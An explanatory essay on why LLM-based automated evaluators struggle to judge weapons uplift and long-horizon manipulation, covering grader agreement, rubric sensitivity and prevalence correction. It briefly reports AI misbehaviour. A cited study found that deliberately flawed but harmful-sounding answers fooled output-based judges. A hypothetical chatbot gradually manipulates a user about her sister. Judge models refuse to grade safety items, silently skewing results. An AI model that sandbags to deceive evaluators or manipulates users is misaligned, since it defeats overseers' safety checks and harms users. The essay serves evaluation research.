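# Automated evaluators in high-context harm domains: why they struggle with weapons assistance and long-horizon manipulation, and what validation they would need

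## What an automated evaluator is asked to decide

An automated evaluator scores an AI model's output without a person reading it. Many current evaluators use a language model that is given the output and a set of written criteria and told to return a score. AI developers and government safety institutes run these evaluators at scale because expert review is slow and expensive. The scores inform judgements about whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

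Automated evaluators have particular difficulty judging whether a model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or manipulate a person gradually over weeks of conversation. In both cases, the answer depends on more than the text the evaluator sees. It also depends on specialist knowledge, who the user is, what else the user could have consulted, and later events that nobody may ever observe. It is still unclear how far to trust the scores in these cases, and what evidence would justify more trust.

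### From prompt to decision

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a complete example that uses a harmless task. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, December 2024) examines whether models give useful scientific guidance. One of its tests asks for instructions to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide without passing the change on to other plants.

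That request is the prompt. The target model (the model under test) answers with a long step-by-step plan. Domain experts have already written a rubric with levels from 0 to 10, each of which adds to the requirements of the levels below it. A judge model, which is a second language model, receives the plan and the rubric, works up through the levels and stops at the first requirement the plan fails. AISI intends the score to track how likely the plan would be to succeed if someone carried it out, and a plan below 5 lacks something fundamental. For the aggregation step, AISI repeats the grading ten times and takes the median. In the final decision, a plan that scores 5 or above counts as feasible. Two experts regrade five randomly chosen feasible plans for each task.

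The experts lowered the scores of more than 70 per cent of the petunia plans they checked. In one common error, the judge model passed plans that named a generic component where the rubric required a particular one. AISI had reported that 86 per cent of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview, the best performer, were feasible. Because the experts downgraded so many of the plans they checked, that figure probably reflects the judge model's leniency as well as the target model's skill. Pencharz and colleagues concede that the component requirement might not matter much to success, in which case the rubric was too strict and the lenient grade was more accurate.

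Some judge models compare two answers and pick the better one, while others score a single answer against a rubric. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested five designs for rubric-based judges on essays, biology answers and attempts to break a model's safeguards. The simplest design, a single rubric, reduced the normalised average gap between judge and expert scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline evaluators, and more elaborate designs did worse.

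Turning a score into a verdict also requires choosing a cut-off. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses a harm scale from 1 to 5 and counts 3 and above as harmful, although level 3 includes content that is merely related to the request. Raising the cut-off to 4 could only lower the harm rate, even with no change in any model's behaviour.

How results from repeated attempts are aggregated matters as much. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from nine countries and the European Union, suggests using averages to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. If a model produces a workable plan once in ten attempts, its average success rate is 10 per cent, but a user who asks ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of receiving at least one workable plan, assuming the attempts are independent. Neither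 statistic measures whether a novice could tell a workable plan from the unworkable ones.

### Four questions behind one score

"Is this output harmful?" can mean asking whether the model refused, whether the content is on a dangerous subject, whether it is correct and usable, or whether it would give this user uplift, which is more ability than the same person would have with other available tools. A single harm score often combines these questions. Each question needs more context than the one before, and its ground truth, the fact that a score should track, costs more to establish.

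A refusal is visible in the text, so anyone who can read can provide ground-truth labels at almost no cost. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list. Refusals are slightly harder to identify in agents, which act through software tools as well as prose, because an agent may refuse only after it has already taken some actions. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) therefore applies a refusal judge to every message in a run. Judge models handle refusals well. In *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for harm judges, every prompted judge model scored above 0.9 for effectiveness on refusals and similar safe responses.

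A grader can easily recognise a dangerous subject from the text and a list of subjects. But the subject is weak evidence of harm, since a newspaper history of a weapons programme and a set of working instructions share a subject. Judge models can also mistake agreement to help for actual help. *HarmMetric Eval* includes responses that agree to a harmful request and then supply nothing useful. One of the judge prompts it tests, from the benchmark JailbreakBench, explicitly classes such responses as non-harmful, yet the judge model gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1.

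Correctness and usability depend on facts that may not appear in the output. AISI's judge model could not check a plan's claims against the world. It occasionally credited a plan with information that the plan did not contain, and it marked down valid methods that the rubric's writers had not listed. Establishing whether a plan is correct and usable takes either hours of expert time or a trial of the plan. A laboratory can try a petunia plan, but nobody can responsibly try a weapons plan, so evaluations of weapons plans have to rely on expert opinion.

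Uplift brings in the user and the alternatives. For one person and one task:

uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success with other available tools

If a beginner would succeed 60 per cent of the time with a chatbot's bread recipe and 55 per cent of the time with an ordinary web search, the recipe gives them an uplift of 5 percentage points. Another beginner, with no other source of advice, might go from 10 per cent to 60. A professional baker gains nothing. The recipe is the same in all three cases, so reading it cannot show which figure applies. *Material uplift* is uplift large enough to cross a threshold fixed in advance.

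Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers use it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, AISI ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied it to differences between model versions. Two reports of uplift may therefore be based on measurements of different things.

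Researchers measure uplift by randomly assigning people to attempt a task with or without a model and comparing the groups, because nobody can attempt the same task for the first time twice. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about such trials and found sample sizes from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. It is also hard to keep the comparison group from using AI, because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) points out, search engines increasingly include it. Even a flawless trial would yield only an average over a group of people and a whole task, whereas checking an evaluator item by item would require an uplift label for each output.

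This gap is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. If an evaluator scores usability but the report presents the result as uplift, the evaluation lacks construct validity, however closely the evaluator matches the experts. External validity is a separate requirement that a result found under test conditions also holds in the world. AISI's test could fail it even with perfect grading, because a written plan involves none of the trial and error of laboratory work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". For dangerous assistance, that pressure favours measuring refusal and subject matter over measuring uplift.

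### High-context harm

High-context harm is harm that nobody can identify from an output alone, because judging it requires expertise or knowledge of the user, the alternatives or later events. CBRN assistance and long-horizon manipulation are both examples. Long-horizon manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning and builds up over many turns or sessions. Publishing someone's home address is not a high-context harm, since the damaging information is in the output itself.

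In both weapons assistance and long-horizon manipulation, a developer can see the conversation but will rarely learn what the user did afterward. The harm also depends on who the user is. Instructions that are useless to a specialist may help a beginner who is stuck, and a remark that has no effect on one reader may influence another who is lonely or already half convinced.

Whether technical instructions would work is a fact about the physical world that doesn't depend on who reads them. A competent specialist can in principle establish it, and two specialists who disagree can point to the step in dispute. Manipulation has no equivalent, because its outcome is a change in what someone believes or chooses, compared with what that person would have believed or chosen otherwise.

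Suppose a chatbot remarks on forty separate evenings that a user's sister has not called. Every message may be true and polite, so an evaluator that scores messages one at a time would probably pass all forty. A psychologist who read the whole transcript might find the pattern worrying, but still would not know whether the user had cut off her sister, or whether the two would have drifted apart without the chatbot. Even an expert's label for manipulation is therefore a guess about an effect on someone's mind, whereas experts on weapons assistance can get close to ground truth on whether a response is usable, though not on how much uplift it provides.

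### Three uses of a score

People use these scores to rank models, to screen outputs so that humans read only the suspicious ones, and to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. An evaluator can be good enough for one of these uses but not another.

Ranking requires only the right order. A judge model that overrates every target model by the same amount still ranks them correctly, but one whose error varies with the target may not. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* (July 2025) notes evidence that judge models tend to favour outputs from their own model family, and that they can prefer longer answers or a particular style. Any of these biases could change the ranking.

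For screening, the worst error is a miss, because nobody reads what the screen lets through. The relevant figures are sensitivity, the share of harmful items that the evaluator flags, and specificity, the share of harmless items that it clears. Low sensitivity is harder to notice than low specificity, which wastes reviewers' time. In AISI's procedure, the experts regraded only plans that the judge model had passed, so their check could reveal leniency but not sound plans that the judge model had wrongly failed.

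A threshold decision requires the score itself to be accurate, because the threshold is a fixed point on the scale. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that their judge model for chemical and biological content largely matched the experts' ordering but gave much higher scores than they did, and they use it only to rank models.

### How to measure agreement between graders

Researchers usually test whether an evaluator suits its job by comparing its scores with an expert's. The two will also agree when they make the same mistake, so agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the expert is right.

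Suppose an expert and a judge model each score six plans for growing tomatoes on a balcony. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a plan counts as workable at 5 or above.

| Plan | Expert's score | Judge model's score | Workable, per expert | Workable, per judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | no | no |
| B | 2 | 5 | no | yes |
| C | 3 | 6 | no | yes |
| D | 4 | 7 | no | yes |
| E | 5 | 8 | yes | yes |
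| F | 7 | 10 | yes | yes |

*Rank correlation* depends only on whether the graders put the plans in the same order. Here they do, so it is 1.0, the maximum. The *offset* is the average difference between the judge model's scores and the expert's, which here is 3 points on a scale of 10.

*Percentage agreement* is the share of plans given the same verdict. The graders agree on A, E and F, three of the six plans, or 50 per cent. Chance accounts for much of that. The expert passes two plans in six and the judge model passes five, and two graders giving random verdicts at those rates would agree about 39 per cent of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.50 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.18. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

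The *intraclass correlation* is calculated from the scores themselves and is roughly the share of their variation that reflects real differences between the plans. The "consistency" version ignores a constant shift and gives 1.0 here, while the "absolute agreement" version treats the shift as error and gives 0.51. Readers therefore need to know which version was used to interpret an intraclass correlation.

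This judge model ranks the plans perfectly. It is tolerable as a screen for workable plans, since it catches both but also sends three poor ones to a reviewer. It is bad at estimating how many plans are workable, because it finds five where the expert finds two. Subtracting 3 from every score would correct this, but only because the gap between the model's scores and the expert's is constant and the expert has already scored every plan.

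Published comparisons show the same effects, though less clearly. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of AI counselling, compared a judge model's harmful-or-not verdicts on 100 dialogues with those of two experts. Agreement ran from 77.9 to 86.8 per cent, but kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced roughly 64 to 80 per cent agreement, which happens when one verdict is much more common than the other. The paper calls the result both "strong alignment" and "fair agreement", but the kappa values support only "fair".

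Averaging can also make a judge model look more reliable than it is on individual outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how well AI agents plan experiments and compared judge scores with those of two experts. When the researchers averaged scores for each target model, the rank correlations were 0.862 and 0.920. On individual outputs they fell to 0.590 and 0.723, because errors that cancel out in an average remain in single scores. The experts agreed with each other about as well on individual outputs (0.651). A judge model with a correlation of 0.92 on averaged scores may therefore rank models well but be unreliable for screening individual outputs.

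Reporting several measures together avoids most of these problems. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how agents respond to computer break-ins, compares its judge models with a human expert and reports a correlation of 0.96, a weighted kappa of 0.94 and an average gap of 0.15 points, with the models slightly stricter than the expert. These figures cover rank order, chance agreement and offset, although they rest on one expert's grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found more mixed results in 13 studies, where correlations between judge models and clinical experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The low values clustered in the assessment of complex clinical texts and in open-ended counselling. Counselling is the closer of these two tasks to judging how a long conversation affects a person.

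## Why judging dangerous help takes much of the knowledge needed to give it

Judging whether an answer would materially help somebody build a weapon takes largely the same expertise as giving that help. Without this expertise, an evaluator will probably reward something else, such as fluent writing. But building the expertise into an evaluator makes it hazardous to publish or share.

The argument runs as follows.

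1. Whether an output gives material uplift depends on the whole task, the user and the other tools available.
2. Most steps in a difficult task stop nobody. An output matters only if it helps with a step that does, so the judge must know which steps are hard.
3. Wrong advice doesn't help, so the judge must be able to spot a wrong step that looks right.
4. Advice that the user could have found in ten minutes adds little, so the judge must know what is already public and how easy it is to find.
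5. Beginners often fail because of things they never thought to ask about, so the judge must know what a novice would fail to notice.
6. A capable adviser to an attacker would need the same knowledge: where people get stuck, which methods work, what a web search leaves out and which mistakes a beginner will make.
7. A judge who can reliably recognise material uplift therefore has much of the knowledge of a capable adviser.

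*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes some of these requirements. It calls for evaluations to cover three things that the model's output doesn't show: what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes or weakens, and which human and physical constraints remain.

A judge can know less than an adviser, because the adviser has to produce a working plan and the judge only has to assess one. The main dispute is over how much easier that makes the judge's job.

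### Two answers about cider

Suppose a beginner asks two chatbots how to turn shop-bought apple juice into cider.

Answer A has twelve numbered steps. It explains how to sterilise the bottle, what an airlock does and which temperature suits the yeast. It also recommends juice with added potassium sorbate, a common preservative, so that the juice won't spoil while the yeast gets going.

Answer B is two lines long. It says to add cider yeast to juice without preservatives, fit an airlock, and leave the bottle at room temperature for two or three weeks.

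Answer B works, but Answer A will probably produce no cider. Potassium sorbate protects juice partly by stopping yeast from multiplying, and it does the same to the yeast the beginner adds. The writing shows no sign of the mistake, and the reason given for the preservative sounds sensible.

A judge who knows nothing about brewing can only score what is visible on the page, with up to 2 points for each quality:

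| Visible quality | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a sensible order | 2 | 2 |
| Ingredients and equipment named | 2 | 2 |
| Enough detail for a beginner | 2 | 0 |
| Reasons given | 2 | 0 |
| Precautions against spoilage | 2 | 1 |
| **Total out of 10** | **10** | **5** |
| Would the juice ferment? | probably not | yes |

The judge rates the answer that fails above the one that works. Language models are prone to this kind of mistake. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judge models for twelve biases, including one related to length, and found that even strong models remained highly susceptible to several.

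Telling the judge about preservatives may not be enough. If "uses juice without preservatives" becomes a sixth criterion worth 2 points, Answer A still wins 10 to 7. Ranking the answers correctly requires knowing that the preservative ruins the batch however good the other eleven steps are. Pencharz and colleagues avoid this problem in their main score, which can't rise past the first requirement a plan fails. They also report a partial-credit score, which adds up points for everything useful in the plan and helps distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Answer A would beat Answer B on such a scale.

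An experienced brewer would also notice that neither answer gives much uplift, because the yeast packet probably has instructions similar to Answer B's. She would also know that Answer A's reader is likely to wait a week with no sign of fermentation and not know what went wrong.

A current language model would very likely catch this error, because home brewers have written about preservatives for years. The harder cases involve facts that few people have written down.

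### Is checking easier than producing?

A common objection is that people can often check work they could not have done themselves. A sudoku takes perhaps half an hour to solve but only a minute to check. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can become a reliable checker while its chance of producing a correct answer rises by no more than a fixed multiple. One of its examples is a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start, which is hard to find but easy to check.

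*Hard2Verify* (2025) provides similar evidence from advanced mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions to open-ended problems, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. On nearly all the problems, the models judged a larger share of steps accurately than they had written correctly.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage directly. They had a model produce many answers, used a model to discard the ones it judged wrong, and compared accuracy before and after:

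generation-verification gap = accuracy of the answers that pass the check − accuracy of all the answers

On small sudoku puzzles, the largest model in the Qwen-2 family got about 9 per cent right, and checking the answers to filter them raised that by 17 percentage points. Smaller models in the family gained almost nothing, even though the rules of sudoku are simple. On trivia questions, the largest model got 41 per cent right, and filtering added less than one percentage point.

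A completed sudoku contains everything needed to check it, but a checker who doesn't know the fact behind a trivia question can't work it out from someone's answer. Much of the practical advice in laboratory work is like trivia in this respect. For example, a checker who doesn't know what potassium sorbate does to yeast can't learn it from Answer A, however carefully they read it.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) suggests that checking facts is sometimes easier than producing them, but only when a model has seen enough text about them. Eight open models trained on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. The paper also tested OpenAI and Google models on real facts with different amounts of coverage. Where coverage was very thin, the models could neither state nor recognise the facts. With more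 coverage they became better at recognising than stating, and with plenty they could do both. For basketball scores from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted the right score 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. For winning lottery numbers, which attract little lasting coverage, the models were not fully reliable at both tasks for any year.

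Song and colleagues may have found no advantage on trivia because their models were checking their own answers. A model that has learned something false will tend both to generate it and to approve it. The same problem can affect evaluators, because judge models and target models often learn from much of the same text.

Davidson and colleagues also found that wrong answers close to the truth were the hardest to reject. They asked models whether a song had held a certain place in the music charts in a certain week. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held that place in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. In the experiments with invented facts, models that had learned a replacement for an old fact stated the new version but still accepted the old one as correct. A judge model with the same weakness might approve a method that specialists abandoned years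 ago.

So checking is likely to be easier than producing when the output contains the evidence for its own correctness, or when the relevant facts are common in the judge model's training data. Much of biology and chemistry is common in that data, including some that is relevant to weapons. But governments classify much of the detailed knowledge about weapons, and specialists have reasons not to publish more. An evaluator's checks will probably be weakest on the details that are hardest to find, which are also the ones that would give an attacker the most uplift.

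### Can a rubric supply the missing knowledge?

A judge model may not need to know the subject if experts have put their knowledge into the rubric. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to national security risks. Each of its 1,235 prompts has its own set of yes-or-no questions, six on average, about what a response contains. A panel of judge models votes on each question, and the score is the share of questions answered yes, weighted by severity.

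Giving a judge model an answer key works very well when the right answers are few and short. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) did this for factual questions, and the judge's verdicts matched a human's 98 to 100 per cent of the time. Reference material can also stand in for human expertise. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two people graded answers to legal questions using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They didn't need specialist legal knowledge, and their agreement was high (kappa 0.88). The judge model agreed with the human verdict on 88.3 per cent of answers. Most of its errors came from being too strict. It failed 15 per cent of the answers that people had passed, but passed only about 3 per cent of the answers they had failed.

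Long answers to open-ended questions are harder to judge, because a rubric can miss errors and reject valid methods that its writer didn't anticipate. Suppose a brewer writes a rubric for the cider task with six requirements: a sterilised bottle, apple juice, added yeast, an airlock, a suitable temperature and enough time. Answer A meets all six, because the brewer has bought plain juice for so long that she never thought to mention preservatives. An answer describing traditional cider fails because it relies on wild yeast from the apples instead of adding yeast.

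Instructions to the judge model involve the same trade-off. In a sample grading prompt, the AI Security Institute tells its judge model that the marking guidance is exhaustive and not to use outside information to mark an answer correct. This stops the judge model from crediting ideas that merely sound plausible, but it also means the traditional cider can't pass, even if the judge model could otherwise recognize that the method works.

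Experts can fix a gap in a rubric only after someone finds it. In the petunia test, Pencharz and colleagues had their experts follow the rubric closely rather than use their own discretion, so the experts' grades could show that the judge model had applied the rubric too leniently, but they were not designed to find errors the rubric didn't cover. The researchers say that such problems are difficult to anticipate and tend to appear as newer models write more detailed plans. Refining the rubric for one task helps little with another. The AI Security Institute also rechecks its judge model when a new target model is much more capable or comes from an unfamiliar family, typically using expert grades for 50 answers in each evaluation.

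Comparing an answer with a reference can require expertise too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on a qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and compared automated grades with those of the real examining committee. The grades differed substantially, even though the automated grader had reference answers. A grader has to decide whether different wording means the same thing and whether an omission matters, which in specialist subjects depends on knowing the field.

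A judge model may also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct answers with wrong ones in an answer key and told 13 judge models to grade by the key. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when the replacements were random, largely because judge models rejected answers that matched the altered key. The problem almost disappeared when the altered key agreed with what the judge model had learned in training. A rubric for a specialised task is most valuable where it corrects a common mistaken belief, and a judge model with this weakness would be most likely to override the rubric there. GPT-5 did much better, losing at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets.

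Rubrics help most when experts can list nearly all the good answers and serious errors in advance. Experts still have to write and maintain them. A rubric that grades an answer's content also doesn't measure how much that content would help a particular user.

### Skill that people can't easily write down

Some of the relevant knowledge is hard to put into any rubric because it is tacit, meaning that people gain it through practice and struggle to explain it in words. A baker can feel when dough has had enough kneading, but "knead until smooth and elastic" means little to someone who has never touched properly kneaded dough. People usually learn this kind of knowledge by working beside someone who already has it, or by failing repeatedly.

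An evaluator can score a written plan too high when carrying it out takes tacit knowledge. The plan might contain every correct step and still be useless to a beginner who lacks the skill. Pencharz and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that require tacit knowledge, and they suggest that working out why an experiment failed is likely to be a major bottleneck in the laboratory. A score for a written plan can't capture that difficulty.

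Missing knowledge can also make the score too low. Suppose a chatbot tells a beginner that healthy cider may smell of rotten eggs for a few days and doesn't need to be thrown away. A judge without brewing experience might see this as a stray remark, and a rubric about ingredients and equipment probably wouldn't include it. But it could keep a nervous beginner from giving up on the batch. Experts may leave such advice out of a rubric because they stopped noticing the problem years ago.

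Tacit knowledge also limits the overlap argument. An attacker may need practical skill that a judge can do without when assessing a text. But the judge still needs to know how much practice the task takes, because that determines how much the text could help the attacker.

### Will stronger judge models close the gap?

Some of the weaknesses above are already shrinking as judge models improve. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o in the altered answer key experiment, and newer models are now available. Song and colleagues also found that more capable models were better at filtering another model's mathematical answers.

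But they found that the same checker helped less as the model producing the answers became more capable, because its mistakes were harder to detect. A better judge model therefore doesn't guarantee better judgements if the target model has improved just as much. The problem is worst for the newest target models, whose answers may draw on knowledge that no available judge model has.

General ability is also a poor substitute for missing facts. In Davidson and colleagues' tests, more reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to overall accuracy in checking statements, but it made OpenAI's models more willing to accept both true and false ones. A panel of different judge models is not a reliable way to correct individual models' mistakes either. A majority vote is most useful when the models make different mistakes, but on stock market prices, OpenAI's and Google's models made mistakes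 on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict, even though each was more than 90 per cent accurate.

Progress may also be slower on specialist advice than on obvious harms. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at identifying explicit harms such as violence. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that answers that sounded harmful but were deliberately flawed fooled every output-based judge tested.

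If judge models eventually learn the relevant facts, the scores should improve. But that would also confirm the overlap argument, because a judge model that can recognise material help with a weapon, and explain why it is material, contains much of the information an attacker would ask for.

### Rubrics and answer keys are sensitive

Because of this overlap, a good rubric for a dangerous task would also be a study guide for it. It would identify the difficult steps, state the correct choices and list the mistakes that beginners make. In a cider-making rubric, the line "uses juice without preservatives" would keep a beginner from wasting a batch, and the equivalent line in a weapons rubric could help an attacker avoid a similar mistake.

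Evaluators fix the gaps described above by expanding the rubric with more valid methods, more common errors and more explanation of which details matter. Each addition makes the scores more accurate but also makes the rubric more useful to an attacker.

Evaluators respond by withholding some material. The AI Security Institute published its grading prompt but redacted the two worked examples in it. For FORTRESS, the benchmark from which *ROK-FORTRESS* developed, the research group Scale Labs wrote 1,010 prompts with rubrics for risks that include weapons and terrorism, and released 500 of them. It used only unclassified information throughout, which makes the benchmark safer to share but means the rubrics can't draw on classified knowledge of what would work.

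Publishing an answer key could help an attacker. It could also make future scores less meaningful, because a target model may learn the answers during training. The AI Security Institute tries to write original questions for this reason.

Secrecy also makes an evaluator harder for outsiders to check. Pencharz and colleagues could describe their petunia task because it was harmless, so readers know that the evaluator was lenient and can debate whether its rubric was too strict. If a developer reports that a model scored 40 per cent on a secret weapons test, an outsider can't tell whether the model is weak, the rubric omits methods that work, or the judge model misread the answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body and publish a statement from it. Somebody outside the company could then check the work, though most researchers still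 couldn't.

### Judge models that refuse to judge

Developers train most language models to avoid dangerous subjects, and that training can interfere with grading. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a case from testing a Brazilian Portuguese model. The benchmark had six safety items, and the judge model refused to score two of them whatever the response said. The software treated each refusal as a normal reply rather than an error, so those items dropped out of the average. Nobody noticed at first, and the team had to correct eight earlier reports.

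In this case the refusals depended on the question, so every target model was missing scores for the same two items. Comparisons between models could still be fair, but a third of the safety items went unmeasured. Refusals that depend on the answer would be more damaging. Suppose a target model gives 100 answers, 10 of them dangerous, and the judge model refuses to score 5 of those 10. The reported rate of dangerous answers would be 5 in 95, or about 5 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. Reporting refused items separately would at least reveal the problem.

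*AfriGuard* (2026), which covers safety and refusals in African languages, reports a similar difficulty. Its early experiments suggested that the "safety-first design" of many models makes them less suitable as judges, particularly in languages with little training data.

Safety training can also shift a judge model's scores without making it refuse. Menezes and colleagues cite Pasch's finding that judge models rate refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than people do. An evaluator with this bias could overrate a cautious model's answers. They also cite a study by Zhang in which changing the judge model's prompt moved the measured rate of harmful responses by up to 24.2 percentage points.

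A developer could avoid refusals by using a judge model without safety training. But a model that knows enough to recognise material help and will discuss it freely is close to the assistant an attacker wants. The developer would have to guard it as carefully as the rubric, so outside researchers could not test either.

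## What can be learned about a judge when the true answers are unknown

A developer can use a judge model to score ten thousand outputs overnight but may only be able to pay experts to label a few hundred. For uplift, even the experts can't supply the true answer. Doctors have a similar problem when they use an imperfect test for a disease they can't confirm directly, and statisticians have worked on it for decades. Their methods can reveal a good deal about a judge from few labels or none, but each method replaces the missing labels with an assumption, and these assumptions are often doubtful for weapons assistance and manipulation.

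### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose 2 per cent of a target model's outputs are truly harmful. An automated evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.85, so it flags 85 per cent of the harmful outputs, and a specificity of 0.95, so it clears 95 per cent of the harmless ones. On 10,000 outputs it would typically give these results:

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 490 | 660 |
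| Cleared | 30 | 9,310 | 9,340 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The evaluator flags 6.6 per cent of outputs, more than three times the true rate of harmful outputs, and only about a quarter of its flags (170 of 660) are correct. It rarely flags a harmless output, but there are 49 harmless outputs for every harmful one.

When harms are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate far more than misses do. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this for content that breaks a platform's rules. In the example, misses lower the measured rate by 0.3 percentage points, while false alarms raise it by 4.9. If only 0.2 per cent of outputs were harmful, about 3 per cent of the flags would be correct.

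This evaluator is still useful as a screen, because a reviewer would read 660 outputs instead of 10,000 and find 170 of the 200 harmful ones. But reporting the 6.6 per cent it flags as the rate of harmful outputs would overstate the true rate, 2 per cent, more than threefold.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, originally for medical screening. The flag rate combines true flags and false ones:

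flag rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives:

base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.066 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.016 / 0.80 = 0.02, the true rate of 2 per cent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for judge models, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a smaller set of human-labelled outputs, called a calibration set.

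The correction works only if those two figures are accurate. The next table keeps the flag rate at 6.6 per cent and the sensitivity at 0.85, and changes only the specificity that the developer believes the evaluator has:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | −0.5% |
| 0.94 | 0.8% |
| 0.95 (true value) | 2.0% |
| 0.96 | 3.2% |
| 0.97 | 4.4% |

An error of two percentage points in the specificity either more than doubles the estimate or produces an impossible value. Errors in the sensitivity matter much less here. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.75 instead of 0.85 would give an estimate of 2.3 per cent.

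An estimate of specificity can easily be off by two points. If experts checked 100 harmless outputs, they would expect the evaluator to flag five, but it would not be unusual for it to flag three or seven, which would give estimates of 0.97 or 0.93. To estimate specificity to within half a point with 95 per cent confidence, they would have to check about 7,300 harmless outputs. Even then, the corrected base rate could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.6 per cent.

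This problem has occurred in real evaluations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge model to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled the uncertainty better. Its judge model decided whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and people labelled 164 pairs to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The researchers recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, varying the sensitivity, the specificity and the selection of papers, so their intervals included the uncertainty from the small calibration set.

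The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. The denominator is then close to zero, so small errors in the numerator become large errors in the corrected rate. An evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.75 would have a denominator of 0.05, so each percentage point of error in its flag rate would move the corrected rate by 20 points.

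An evaluator that never flags anything leaves nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents handling transactions over many turns, and in one batch of conversations the automated check flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is almost no evidence of how common the problems are. An evaluator that judges one message at a time and passes all forty remarks about an absent sister would also report a rate of zero, even if the remarks are manipulative when taken together.

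### Carrying a calibration over to another model

Expert labels are expensive, so a developer might measure an evaluator's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every new target model. This is valid only if the evaluator makes mistakes at the same rates on each model's outputs.

Suppose a developer measured an evaluator's specificity as 0.95 on Model A. Models A and B both produce harmful outputs 2 per cent of the time, but Model B writes longer and more technical answers to harmless questions. The evaluator wrongly flags more of these answers, so its specificity on Model B is 0.93. It flags 8.6 per cent of Model B's outputs. Correcting that figure with the calibration from Model A gives an estimated base rate of about 4.5 per cent, which makes Model B look more than twice as dangerous as Model A.

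The same thing can happen within one model's outputs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* warns that the correction fails if high-risk items are harder to label than the items in the calibration set. Developers often build calibration sets from clear examples, because experts can label those quickly, and the evaluator will probably do worse on borderline cases. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that lets error rates vary between kinds of output, but someone still has to know roughly the rate for each kind.

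All of this assumes that the labels are true. Nobody has true labels for uplift on individual outputs, so no version of the correction can turn a usability score into a rate of uplift.

### Several judges and no true answers

Some methods try to estimate graders' accuracy without true labels by comparing several graders' scores on the same items. Dawid and Skene published one in 1979. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each grader's error rates against that guess. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to graders with lower estimated error rates, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

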